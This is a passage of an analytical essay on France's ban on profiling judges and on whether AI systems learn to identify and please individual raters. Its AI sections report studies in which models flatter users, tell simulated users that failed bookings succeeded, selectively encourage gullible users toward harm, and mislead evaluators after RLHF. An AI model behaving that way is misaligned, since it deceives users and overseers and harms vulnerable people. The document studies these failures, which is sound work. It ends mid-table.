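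The Council gave its reasoning in two paragraphs. In the first, it explained that the legislature wanted to prevent people from using personal data to profile judges and clerks, because profiles could lead to pressure or strategic choice of court and so distort the working of justice. In the second, it concluded that the ban draws no unjustified distinction between litigants and doesn't upset the balance between the parties. It therefore found no breach of Articles 6 and 16 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which protect equality and legal guarantees.

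The ban formally treats all litigants alike, but local lawyers keep their inside knowledge of judges. The deputies reasonably argued that published data could make litigants more equal, and the Council did not discuss that argument.

The decision also leaves two questions open. The Council didn't examine whether the ban violates freedom of expression, which the deputies had invoked against other parts of Article 33, such as the rules on copies of rulings, but not against the ban. It only added its usual formula that the ban breaches no other constitutional requirement. It also approved only the sentence that contains the ban, and didn't consider whether five years in prison is a proportionate penalty, which is one of the critics' main complaints.

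The Council described the ban as covering names in rulings that courts publish electronically. The ban's wording doesn't include that limit, though it sits in the articles on electronic publication. Outsiders can also ask a court registry for a copy of a ruling, and Article 33 deals with those copies separately. A lawyer who built a profile from paper copies, or from a firm's own case files, could therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply, but it isn't clear that a criminal court would agree.

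### Was the ban justified?

French judges worried most about pressure. Langford and Madsen report that the judges argued that statistics with names attached push them towards the average, so a judge who thinks a case deserves an unusual outcome may hesitate to order it. The recent dismissals of American immigration judges with high grant rates show that this fear has some basis. The French constitution protects judges from removal, but a hostile press campaign or a missed promotion could still influence them.

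However, the ban may do little to prevent pressure on judges from above. A ministry or court president has internal records of each judge's decisions and doesn't need published rulings to find out which judges are lenient. The ban is better suited to stopping outsiders, such as a campaign group that wants to publish a list of the judges who release the most defendants.

The argument that profiling would help litigants choose their court is weaker. Plaintiffs in Waco and Alabama chose judges by reputation and guesswork, and they could do so only because the rules let them reach a particular judge. A profile would be of little use to French litigants if they can't do this, and if they can, assigning cases at random would address the problem more directly than banning statistics.

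Supporters of the ban have a better case on crude scores, since few newspaper readers would correct for case mix or a short record. But that is a reason to set standards, such as a minimum number of cases and comparisons only between judges who receive cases at random. The French ban covers crude scores and careful studies alike. It also doesn't stop rumours, and if local lawyers wrongly believe that a judge always sides with landlords, a researcher cannot lawfully use the judge's rulings to correct them.

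Langford and Madsen argue that the ban violates freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the Convention, a restriction must have a legitimate aim, be necessary in a democratic society, and rest on a law clear enough for people to know what it forbids. They accept that France could show a legitimate aim, because the European Court of Human Rights has allowed states to protect judges from unfounded attacks. Their main objections are that the ban covers all research, commercial or not, that its limits are unclear, and that five years in prison is far too severe.

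French criminal courts must read offences narrowly, so a court would have to stretch the text of the law to convict a professor for attributing a doctrine to a particular judge. Two scholars who studied French judges on international courts overstate the risk when they suggest that ordinary legal scholarship, which often makes such attributions, comes close to being a crime. But researchers can't be sure, and the uncertainty alone may discourage them. After their study, the two scholars wondered whether they could safely travel to France.

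Langford and Madsen also suspect that France wanted to avoid exposing variation and bias more than it wanted to shield judges from unfair attacks. The wording of the 2018 amendment gives them some support, because the harm Terlier and colleagues named was that people could say one judge is harsher than another. When that is true, as it sometimes is, people in the harsher judge's court have an obvious interest in knowing it.

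A reader commenting on Langford and Madsen's post argued that litigants who ask a judge to step aside for bias normally have to point to the judge's conduct, which may require analyzing past decisions. If the ban covers such requests, it weakens a safeguard for fair trials, but if it doesn't, litigants have a lawful reason to build a profile.

On balance, the dangers were real, but the law was much broader than they required. Parliament could have banned the sale of individual profiles, or their use to harass judges or choose courts, while exempting research that met basic standards. The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on whether the ban violates the Convention.

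### The Ludet report

The argument about publishing judges' names continued after the ban. In May 2025 the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025) repeated its warnings about safety, independence and forum shopping, and recalled that in 2018 it had seen little benefit in publishing names at all. The union is influential, having won 61% of the vote in the profession's latest elections, according to Union syndicale des magistrats (2026).

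By then the government was reconsidering the publication of rulings. In February 2025 the justice minister asked a working group under Daniel Ludet, a retired judge of France's highest civil and criminal court, to review it, and the group reported in July. The most pressing problem it described was that people were insulting and threatening magistrates by name, mostly on social media. Under the existing rules, courts hide a judge's name only if publishing it would threaten the safety or privacy of the judge or those close to them. The judge has to request this individually and explain the circumstances.

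Threats against judges are a different problem from profiling, and the 2019 ban does nothing about them, because someone who wants to threaten a judge needs only one ruling and the name of the judge who made it.

The group almost unanimously favoured removing the names of all magistrates, clerks and lawyers before publication. The national bar council didn't want judges' names removed, but said that if they were, lawyers' names should be removed too. The group also proposed hiding the names of companies, after business organisations complained that rulings could reveal sensitive information to competitors.

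Without these details, the rulings would be less useful to legal publishers and software companies. The Ludet report therefore proposed a separate, paid service that would supply fuller rulings to people whose professional, commercial or research work depends on them. Users would sign an agreement with the Cour de cassation setting out what they could do with the data. The working group's draft law kept the ban on profiling, with the same penalties, so a company that signed would receive the judges' names but could not use them to compare judges.

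The group's near-unanimity is less impressive given who its members were. Apart from three law professors, the twelve were nearly all judges, prosecutors and other justice officials. None was listed as a practising lawyer, a journalist or a representative of a software company, although the group interviewed outsiders.

Removing names would probably protect judges in obscure cases, where a losing party's relatives might otherwise find the judge through a search engine. It would help less in the cases that attract the most anger, because those hearings are usually public and reporters can name the judge. The group distinguished between holding a trial in public and later publishing the ruling, and it proposed changes only to publication.

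### Article 10 of the 2026 bill

Article 10 of the government's 2026 bill on criminal justice and respect for victims would have hidden the names of magistrates, clerks and lawyers in published rulings and in the copies that courts give to third parties. The Senate removed lawyers from the article. Bergantz and Miller (2026), in *Amendement N° CL362*, tried to add lawyers back because lawyers' representatives had told them that hiding everyone's name except the lawyers' would be inconsistent.

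In the National Assembly, deputies from opposite ends of the political spectrum attacked the whole article. In *Amendement N° 6*, Sacha Houlié (2026) argued that removing names would make rulings harder to understand, weaken the rights of the defence and risk putting court data in private hands. He had also signed the amendment that created the profiling ban in 2018. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want the public to know who decided a case and still oppose ranking judges.

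In the communist group's *Amendement N° 26*, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that well-funded companies could keep building their own databases or reconstruct the missing names, while citizens and independent researchers lost access. The radical-left group, in its amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website, invoked Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration, which gives society the right to hold public officials to account. The far-right National Rally also wanted to delete the bill's article, as Josserand, Allisio and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Amendement N° 387*. The Assembly adopted the deletion.

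A joint committee of deputies and senators deleted all of Article 10 from the bill. The committee had to agree on a single text after the Assembly passed the amended bill on 7 July 2026, and *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien, 2026) presented the result the next day. In the committee's text, which the Sénat published, Article 10 reads only "Supprimé" (deleted). The Assembly approved the compromise on 8 July by 283 votes to 156 (Assemblée nationale, *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes*, 2026).

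The Article 10 in the final text is easy to confuse with the earlier one. The Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (2026), adopted on 9 July, renumbered the articles, and the new Article 10 deals mainly with pre-trial detention. The bill became law 2026-651 on 23 July, according to the Direction des affaires criminelles et des grâces' *Entrée en vigueur des dispositions pénales de la loi n° 2026-651* (2026). French courts therefore still publish judges' names by default, and using those names to profile a judge is still a crime.

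### Who can still build a profile?

A ban on profiling fails differently from removing judges' names, because it leaves the data available. A law firm can still download a judge's rulings, ask a language model to summarise what persuades that judge, and tailor its next brief accordingly. No one outside the firm is likely to find out unless somebody leaks the summary. But researchers and journalists have to publish their comparisons of judges, which gives prosecutors the evidence.

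The ban therefore probably does more to stop public audits than private tailoring. That is unfortunate, because an audit can reveal unfairness to everyone, while a private profile mainly helps the client who paid for it. The ban does restrain vendors, who have to advertise to sell, so French lawyers can't subscribe to a service like Lex Machina's judge reports. This makes profiling more expensive and less common, but a firm with enough technical staff can do the work itself.

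Removing judges' names would stop some of those firms, since they could no longer sort published rulings by judge. But the parties to a case would still know who decided it, so those who go to court often could build profiles from their own files, as K/Bidi and colleagues feared.

Suppose ten judges decide 2,000 insurance disputes a year between them, and one insurer is a party to a fifth of these. The insurer receives 400 rulings a year, or 120 per judge after three years. A lawyer who handles 30 such disputes a year would have nine per judge over the same period. With the 20-case prior from earlier, a judge's own record would get 86% of the weight in the insurer's estimate of that judge's grant rate, but only 31% in the lawyer's. The state is a party to every immigration case, so the government would have the most complete files of all.

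If a published ruling still showed the court, chamber and date, others might recover the missing names by matching it with a list of the judges who sat that day. This would take effort, which again favours organisations with money.

Licences like those the Ludet group proposed would give the Cour de cassation some control. It would know who had the names, and could write inspections into the agreement or cut off a company that misused the names. However, licensed companies could still build profiles in secret, and people who couldn't get or afford a licence would have no way to check the results.

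Openness elsewhere avoids that imbalance but exposes judges. TRAC publishes the denial rates of named American immigration judges, and Rehaag does the same for members of Canada's refugee tribunal. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation to which France belongs, was more cautious. Its non-binding 2018 ethical charter on AI in the courts placed judge profiling among the uses that need more scientific study before adoption. France wrote its criminal ban at about the same time.

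| Approach | Who can build a private profile | Who can lawfully publish a comparison of named judges |
|---|---|---|
| French law since 2019 | Anyone prepared to break the law unseen | Nobody |
| Ludet group's proposal | Licence holders prepared to break the law; frequent litigants with their own files | Nobody |
| Article 10 of the 2026 bill | Frequent litigants with their own files | Nobody, if the ban stayed in force |
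| American immigration courts | Anyone | Anyone |

A lawyer who profiles a judge using the firm's own files might also be violating the 2019 ban, if the ban covers more than electronically published rulings. Either way, the firm would be unlikely to be found out.

None of the French arrangements allows a public audit, although the licensing system could have. The Cour de cassation could give approved researchers the judges' names if they agreed to report only pseudonymous results and to let an independent reviewer check for errors and for details that might identify someone. The public would then learn how much outcomes depend on the judge without getting a ranking of named individuals. The Ludet report came close, listing research among the purposes of the fuller data. But its draft law kept the profiling ban without an exception for researchers, so a licensed academic who compared judges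 would have risked the same five years in prison as a company selling scores.

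## Can an AI system learn who is judging it and what that person rewards?

Some French judges wanted their names removed from published rulings because a ruling without a name is hard to add to a judge's profile. Similarly, an AI system can tailor its output to a particular rater only if something distinguishes that rater from the others.

A system can learn in training what most raters prefer, such as long answers, without any information about individual raters. Developers can also tell the system who the person is, through an identity label in the training data or stored notes about a user. Without this information, the system may still be able to infer who the person is, or what type of person they are, from cues in the conversation.

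### What it is worth to tell raters apart

Suppose two raters each judge half of a system's answers. These are their chances of approving:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Short answer | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Best length for that rater | 80% | 70% | 75% |

A system that can't tell the raters apart can get at most 55% approval, by always writing long answers. A system that can always tell them apart gets 75%. The 20-point difference is the tailoring gain defined earlier, applied to raters instead of judges.

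Most cues are imperfect. A system that mistakes each rater for the other writes short answers for A and long ones for B, and gets 25% approval on average. If a cue is right with probability c for either rater, the approval rate is (25 + 50c)%. A cue that is right 90% of the time therefore gives 70%, or three-quarters of the possible gain. If a cue is right less than 60% of the time, the system would do better to ignore it and always write long answers.

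### What pooled training can learn

To tailor its answers to individual raters, a system would need a record of who made each judgement. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, points out that the standard training method drops that record. The reward model then fits an average rater who may not resemble anyone. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. Their choices cancel out, so the reward model scores both answers about the same.

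Pooling ratings doesn't cancel out tastes that raters share. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier for PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants. They trained a small language model on the participants' pooled ratings. Its first answers averaged about 355 characters, versus 306 for the off-the-shelf model. Across all the models tested, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. Some of this preference for length may be sensible, since a longer answer can contain more information.

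Kirk and colleagues note that a system can also learn to suit individual raters even when their judgements are pooled. The training data no longer show who the rater was, but they still contain the prompt. If A mostly asks about tax law and B mostly asks for poems, a system trained on their pooled judgements can learn to write long answers about tax and short poems. Its answers would then suit both raters, although nobody had told it that there were two.

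### Reward models that take the person as an input

A personalised reward model scores answers with r(prompt, answer, person) instead of r(prompt, answer). *FaST* (2025) uses a simple version that scores each answer on a list of features and multiplies each score by a weight specific to that person.

Suppose the features are length and warmth. A long, cool answer scores 1 for length and 0 for warmth, and a short, warm one scores 0 and 1. If someone's weights are 2 for length and 0.5 for warmth, the long answer leads by 1.5 points, and that person has an 82% chance of choosing it under the rule for comparisons given earlier. If someone's weights are −1 for length and 0.5 for warmth, the short answer leads by 1.5 points, and the chance of choosing the long one is 18%.

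Developers can learn the features from everyone's data and only the weights from the individual's. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) first fits a set of basic reward functions to many people's choices, then keeps those functions fixed and fits a new person's weights to a small set of that person's choices. Another option is to give the reward model the person's past comparisons, or a written summary of them, as input text. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements a short record by using a person's few comparisons to predict how they would judge other answers, then training on those predictions. Training a separate model for each person, as in *TIGER*, takes far more data.

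If people fall into known types, a system can learn a lot about a rater from a few judgements. In the example with A and B, it could show an unknown rater one long answer and guess from the verdict whether the rater was A or B. That would raise its later approval rate from 55% to 63%. Five long answers would raise it to 70%, as much as the cue that is right 90% of the time. But real people differ in many more ways than A and B do, and nobody gives the system a list of types.

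### How much personalisation adds

Besides the pooled model, Kirk and colleagues trained a personalised version that placed ten learned tokens, specific to the participant, in front of each prompt. To test it, the same participants talked to four models without knowing which was which.

| Model | Chosen for best first answer | Rating compared with the off-the-shelf model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
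| Trained on ratings, with the person's identity | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Off-the-shelf | 22.0% | 0 |
| Off-the-shelf, with a written profile of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three-quarters of the personalised model's advantage in ratings came from training on everyone's judgements. The person's own record added about 1.5 points out of 100, a small but statistically significant gain. The models with a written profile did worst, largely because they wrote shorter answers.

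Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found even less. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, then measured how well the model predicted choices with and without the deviations. For 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations were no more useful on PRISM. For a new person with only five comparisons, fitting personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with treating that person as average, much as lawyers misread judges when they rely on short records.

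The method might have been unable to detect personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it by planting artificial ones in the PRISM data. They gave two groups of users opposite preferences, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong, simple differences, but it could still miss weaker ones or ones that depend on the topic.

They also found an error that had inflated results for LoRe, an earlier method of the same type. Its published code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the chosen answer by checking for brackets, much as a program could predict French appeal rulings from the court's stock phrases. After they fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

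Other tests are more favourable but less like ordinary rating. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), one of the paper's authors judged image captions first as someone making a picture book and then as a magazine editor. On 100 new images, the model fitted to the picture-book role beat the other by 89 to 5, with 6 ties, when the annotator judged in that role. When the annotator judged as the editor, the editor's model won by 93 to 3. Tailoring clearly works when tastes are consistent and very different. But the annotator was following instructions and knew the hypothesis, so the test is weak evidence of how much real raters differ.

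Researchers also tend to pick the people and questions for which personalisation is most likely to work. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept 131 of a dataset's 13,383 users. The filters removed people with fewer than five comparisons, questions with little room for personal taste, and pairs of answers on which AI judges mostly agreed. Such filtering makes sense for comparing methods, but a gain measured on the filtered data would overstate what personalisation adds for a typical user.

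Written profiles predict people's preferences better than guessing, but not by much. Kirk and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o a participant's demographics and self-description, then asked it to rank the participant's four conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants themselves ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 69% of the time, and a profile can hardly be expected to predict their rankings better than their own ratings do.

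The evidence so far suggests that knowing the individual rater adds a point or two in general-purpose chat. This gain is much smaller than the 20 points in the example, mainly because A and B want opposite things and most people in these datasets don't seem to. Tailoring may help more in specialised work, where experts can hold strong and opposed views about what counts as good.

### What a rater's writing gives away

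A system that isn't told who the rater is needs a cue to identify them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) showed in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* that crowd workers leave recognisable patterns in the examples they write for language datasets. In one set of science questions, adding the worker's ID to each example raised a model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. A model trained to recognise workers from their questions alone reached an F1 score of 0.8 on the worker who had written 24% of the set. Accuracy fell by up to 23 points when the test questions came from workers whose questions were not in the training data.

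These workers wrote questions but did not score answers. A rater who only clicks on the better of two texts leaves a model much less to recognise them by. But many raters also write. PRISM participants, for example, typed their own prompts and then judged the replies, so each model had a sample of the rater's prose before it answered.

Language models have since become much better at reading such samples. In 2023 Staab and colleagues showed that the models could infer personal traits from what people write online. The models relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but made the work far cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people by name. They took the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and gave summaries without names or links to an agent that could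 search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

The same agent also tried to identify scientists from partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which an AI asked them how they used AI tools. From 33 interviews that mentioned the scientist's past research, the agent appears to have identified nine people correctly and two wrongly.

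By April 2026 a model could sometimes identify a writer from their prose without searching the web. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. She had turned memory off, and a friend got the same result on his own computer. The model failed to identify friends of hers who had published little, but it often guessed someone else from their circle. A rater's writing may therefore reveal which group they belong to even when a model can't name them.

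The newest test, and the closest to judging, comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). It used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Peer reviewers are adjudicators too, since they score papers under a rule and explain why. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time from a single review, without web access or a list of candidates. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, it did so 76% of the time when also given the conference's public list of reviewers.

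How well a model can identify someone depends on how much that person has published. Desai and colleagues asked the model to rate how well it knew each reviewer's name, from 0 to 3. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. Letting the model reason for longer helps with people in between, and raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit accounts it knew slightly. Specialist raters such as academics are therefore much easier to identify than crowd workers who have never written under their own names.

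Models can identify people from the content of their writing as well as its style. In a test by Desai and colleagues, two models named the reviewer about 41% of the time from a set of private reviews. After another model reworded the reviews to disguise the author while keeping the meaning, the two models still named the reviewer about 15% of the time.

A model that can name a rater may still be unable to predict what the rater rewards. Desai and colleagues found that models store more about people than their names. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote imitations of people's comments. For accounts that it both knew well and could recognise, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the right person 45% of the time. But the study didn't test whether a model's record of how somebody writes helps to predict what they approve of, and a person who writes tersely may enjoy long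 answers.

Knowing what type of person a rater is may be enough to predict their ratings. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that adding raters' demographics or survey answers improved predictions of their individual ratings by 10%, while adding their ID numbers may have made the predictions worse. An ID is useful only when the system has many past ratings from that person. A system that can infer a rater's age, profession or politics from a prompt can use the records of similar people instead.

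### Do raters stay the same?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a judgement may depend partly on the rater's state at the time, such as stress after hours of reading about abuse or self-harm. This challenges the assumption, made by anyone who profiles a rater, that the rater will judge tomorrow as they did yesterday. In their version of the comparison rule, the score becomes r(prompt, answer | state), so one person can have several sets of preferences.

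The example shows what this would do to a profile. Suppose rater A works under strain a quarter of the time:

| Rater A | Rested | Under strain | Average, strained 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves long answers | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Approves short answers | 5% | 65% | 20% |

The earlier profile is this average, which doesn't describe A at any actual moment. A system that follows it writes long answers and gets 80% of them approved. A system that could also detect strain would switch to short answers when A was under strain and get 87.5% approved. If A's workload grew until A was under strain three-quarters of the time, A would approve long and short answers equally often, and the earlier profile would no longer help a system choose between them.

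Strain that affects many raters at once could also be mistaken for a shared habit. Suppose it affects 20% of judgements and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a reassuring answer. The pooled preference for reassurance then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove this shift, and training can enlarge it, because the system learns to produce more of whatever scores slightly higher.

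All of this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from raters, and their numbers are illustrations. The evidence that the work causes strain comes mostly from content moderators, who screen violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether a rater's choices drift within a session, and whether many raters shift together after a change in working conditions. The most direct test would compare each rater's choices with how much distressing material that rater has seen, but only companies hold the necessary records.

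However, when Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because people may be reluctant to disown their own words, and their ratings can vary from day to day even if their general principles stay fixed. A profile of a rater's principles probably stays accurate for years. A profile of their actual ratings may become outdated as quickly as the immigration judges' records did, but how long it would stay accurate is unknown.

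### Products in use and paid raters

Some AI products already have information about the person whose approval they need. According to Kirk and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people use services with personalisation, and deployed systems usually personalise by adding facts about the user to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation begins. An assistant with its memory on can therefore distinguish the person checking its work from other people. It is less certain that the system uses this information well. Written profiles made answers less popular in *PRISM-X*, but the models there were smaller and older than today's commercial ones.

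A model can also receive identifying information by accident. Desai and colleagues mostly avoided coding tools and chat apps in their experiments because, in an early run, Claude Code had quoted the account holder's email address when asked who wrote a text. In *claude knows who you are*, a blogger with a small following reports that Claude could identify him from his custom instructions, even after he removed his location and some of the preferences most likely to identify him.

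Much less is known about the paid raters whose judgements train commercial models. Personalised reward models have worked to some degree in experiments, but none of the studies described here shows a developer using one on its own raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that even the preference data open to researchers doesn't reliably include rater IDs, so outsiders can't easily check whether developers do this.

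The claim that commercial models learn to recognise individual raters during training is therefore conjecture. They could do so, because models can infer identity from text and pooled training can pick up preferences that go with certain prompts. This is most plausible for raters who write their own prompts and judge thousands of replies. When a rater only compares finished answers to somebody else's prompt, the model's input contains nothing that rater wrote.

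## What happens when an AI system tailors its output to one person's approval?

A system that can tell who is judging it should often adapt to that person. A doctor and a patient who ask about the same drug need different answers, and someone reading on a phone may want a short one. Language, detail and format can all change without making an answer less true. Adapting becomes a problem when it raises approval without raising quality, for example when a system makes up references for a reviewer who never checks them.

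A useful test is whether the person would still approve after learning the truth about the answer and how the system chose it. Suppose a system writes code for three reviewers:

- Ana likes short functions, so the system writes short functions. She wouldn't mind learning why.
- Ben always runs the same two simple tests, so the system writes code that passes them and fails on harder inputs. He would withdraw his approval once he knew that the code was wrong.
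- Carla gives higher marks to reports that praise her earlier work, so the system praises it. The report may be accurate, but she would probably mark it down if she knew why the praise was there.

The test also gives sensible results for lawyers. Of the two kinds of tailored brief described earlier, only the one framed to exploit a judge's weakness would fail it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 paper with experiments in the US, the UK and India, also measures method and result separately: how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and whether they change what people believe or do. Separate measures are needed because manipulative tactics don't always work, and honest answers can also persuade people.

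The test needs adjusting for overseers, because some people would happily accept flattery even after learning everything. That may be their own business when they are chatting for fun, but an overseer's approval is supposed to follow a rule, so the test should be whether the approval would still be justified under that rule.

A system might also change what the person wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning individual preferences, but concedes that such systems could gradually shift people's preferences to serve other ends, which it calls "preference laundering". Someone whose preferences have shifted this way might approve of the result even after full disclosure, so it is fairer to ask whether they would have approved before the shift.

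### How much do people reward agreement?

Sycophancy is the best-studied way to win approval without raising quality. In one early test, researchers asked a model a factual question, replied "Are you sure?" and checked whether it dropped a correct answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that models often did, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025).

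Sharma's team also studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers compared AI answers for the AI company Anthropic. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the team's findings that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training an AI to satisfy a model of such preferences sometimes led it to agree with users rather than answer truthfully.

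Tailoring output to one person's approval makes it harder to oversee a system by challenging its answers. If a reviewer questions an answer and the system changes it, the system may have found an error or may have given in. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the two look the same from outside.

Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong, and early studies didn't always separate agreement with right users from agreement with wrong ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On test examples, the grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

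| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People preferred agreement only weakly, and the preference was often strongest when the user was right. When users made moral claims that were wrong, the gap in favour of agreement varied by dataset. It was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and −2 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

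Human feedback therefore doesn't always reward flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, and training can amplify a small preference.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a language model as the judge. The judge followed grading rules that another model had written for values such as supportiveness. The supportiveness rules penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", although nobody had asked for that. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, the result shows that replacing human raters with a written rule doesn't necessarily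 remove the reward for agreement.

### Training on users' thumbs-up

Users give a system more information about themselves than most paid raters do, because they write the messages it answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the possible effects of training on users' approval.

The researchers used language models to play the users of a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The simulated users gave positive or negative feedback on its answers, and a training method made well-received answers more likely. The researchers repeated this cycle until approval stopped rising. They tested four settings, including therapy-style conversations and help with booking travel.

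The chatbot soon learned bad behaviour when every simulated user rewarded it. In the booking setting, the reservation tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

The therapy setting is more relevant to profiling. The researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning they would approve of being encouraged to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. The researchers report that the effect didn't depend on telling the chatbot these users were gullible.

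An example with invented numbers shows why training would find such a small group:

| Approval from | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Whichever suits the user | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

The advice has changed completely for the gameable users, but the tailoring gain is only 1.2 points, which a developer might welcome as a minor improvement. If the developer read 50 random conversations, there would be a 36% chance that none of them involved a gameable user.

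Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. The chatbot scored about the same on them after training in which 2% of users were gameable. In the booking setting, when the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

This experiment is dated, and its chatbot was small even for 2024, though larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. The bigger limitation is that the users were simulated. The researchers decided what gameable users would reward and wrote a cue to their gullibility into the conversation. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to identify and exploit such users if they exist and leave a cue, but not how many real users are like that. Nobody appears to have repeated it with real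 people.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI soon provided a real example of the more general problem. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

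The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings are a plausible cause, but because OpenAI made several changes at once, their effect has not been isolated.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied on approval, which can't show whether people are approving of the wrong thing. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and had no release test for sycophancy.

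*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in use, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and polite farewells are common, so the models learned to score those highly. The models also favoured long answers over clarifying questions. The developers kept them only to help rank candidate answers.

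The GPT-4o episode supports the idea that user feedback can make a real product more sycophantic. OpenAI describes a change in the model's general behaviour, so the episode is not evidence of targeting individual users. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company was introducing more personalisation features to give users more control. These features might help people who dislike flattery, but they could also give the model more information about who enjoys it.

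### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

A model that knows nothing about its individual evaluators might still learn what weaknesses they share. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly. They saw outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

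| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
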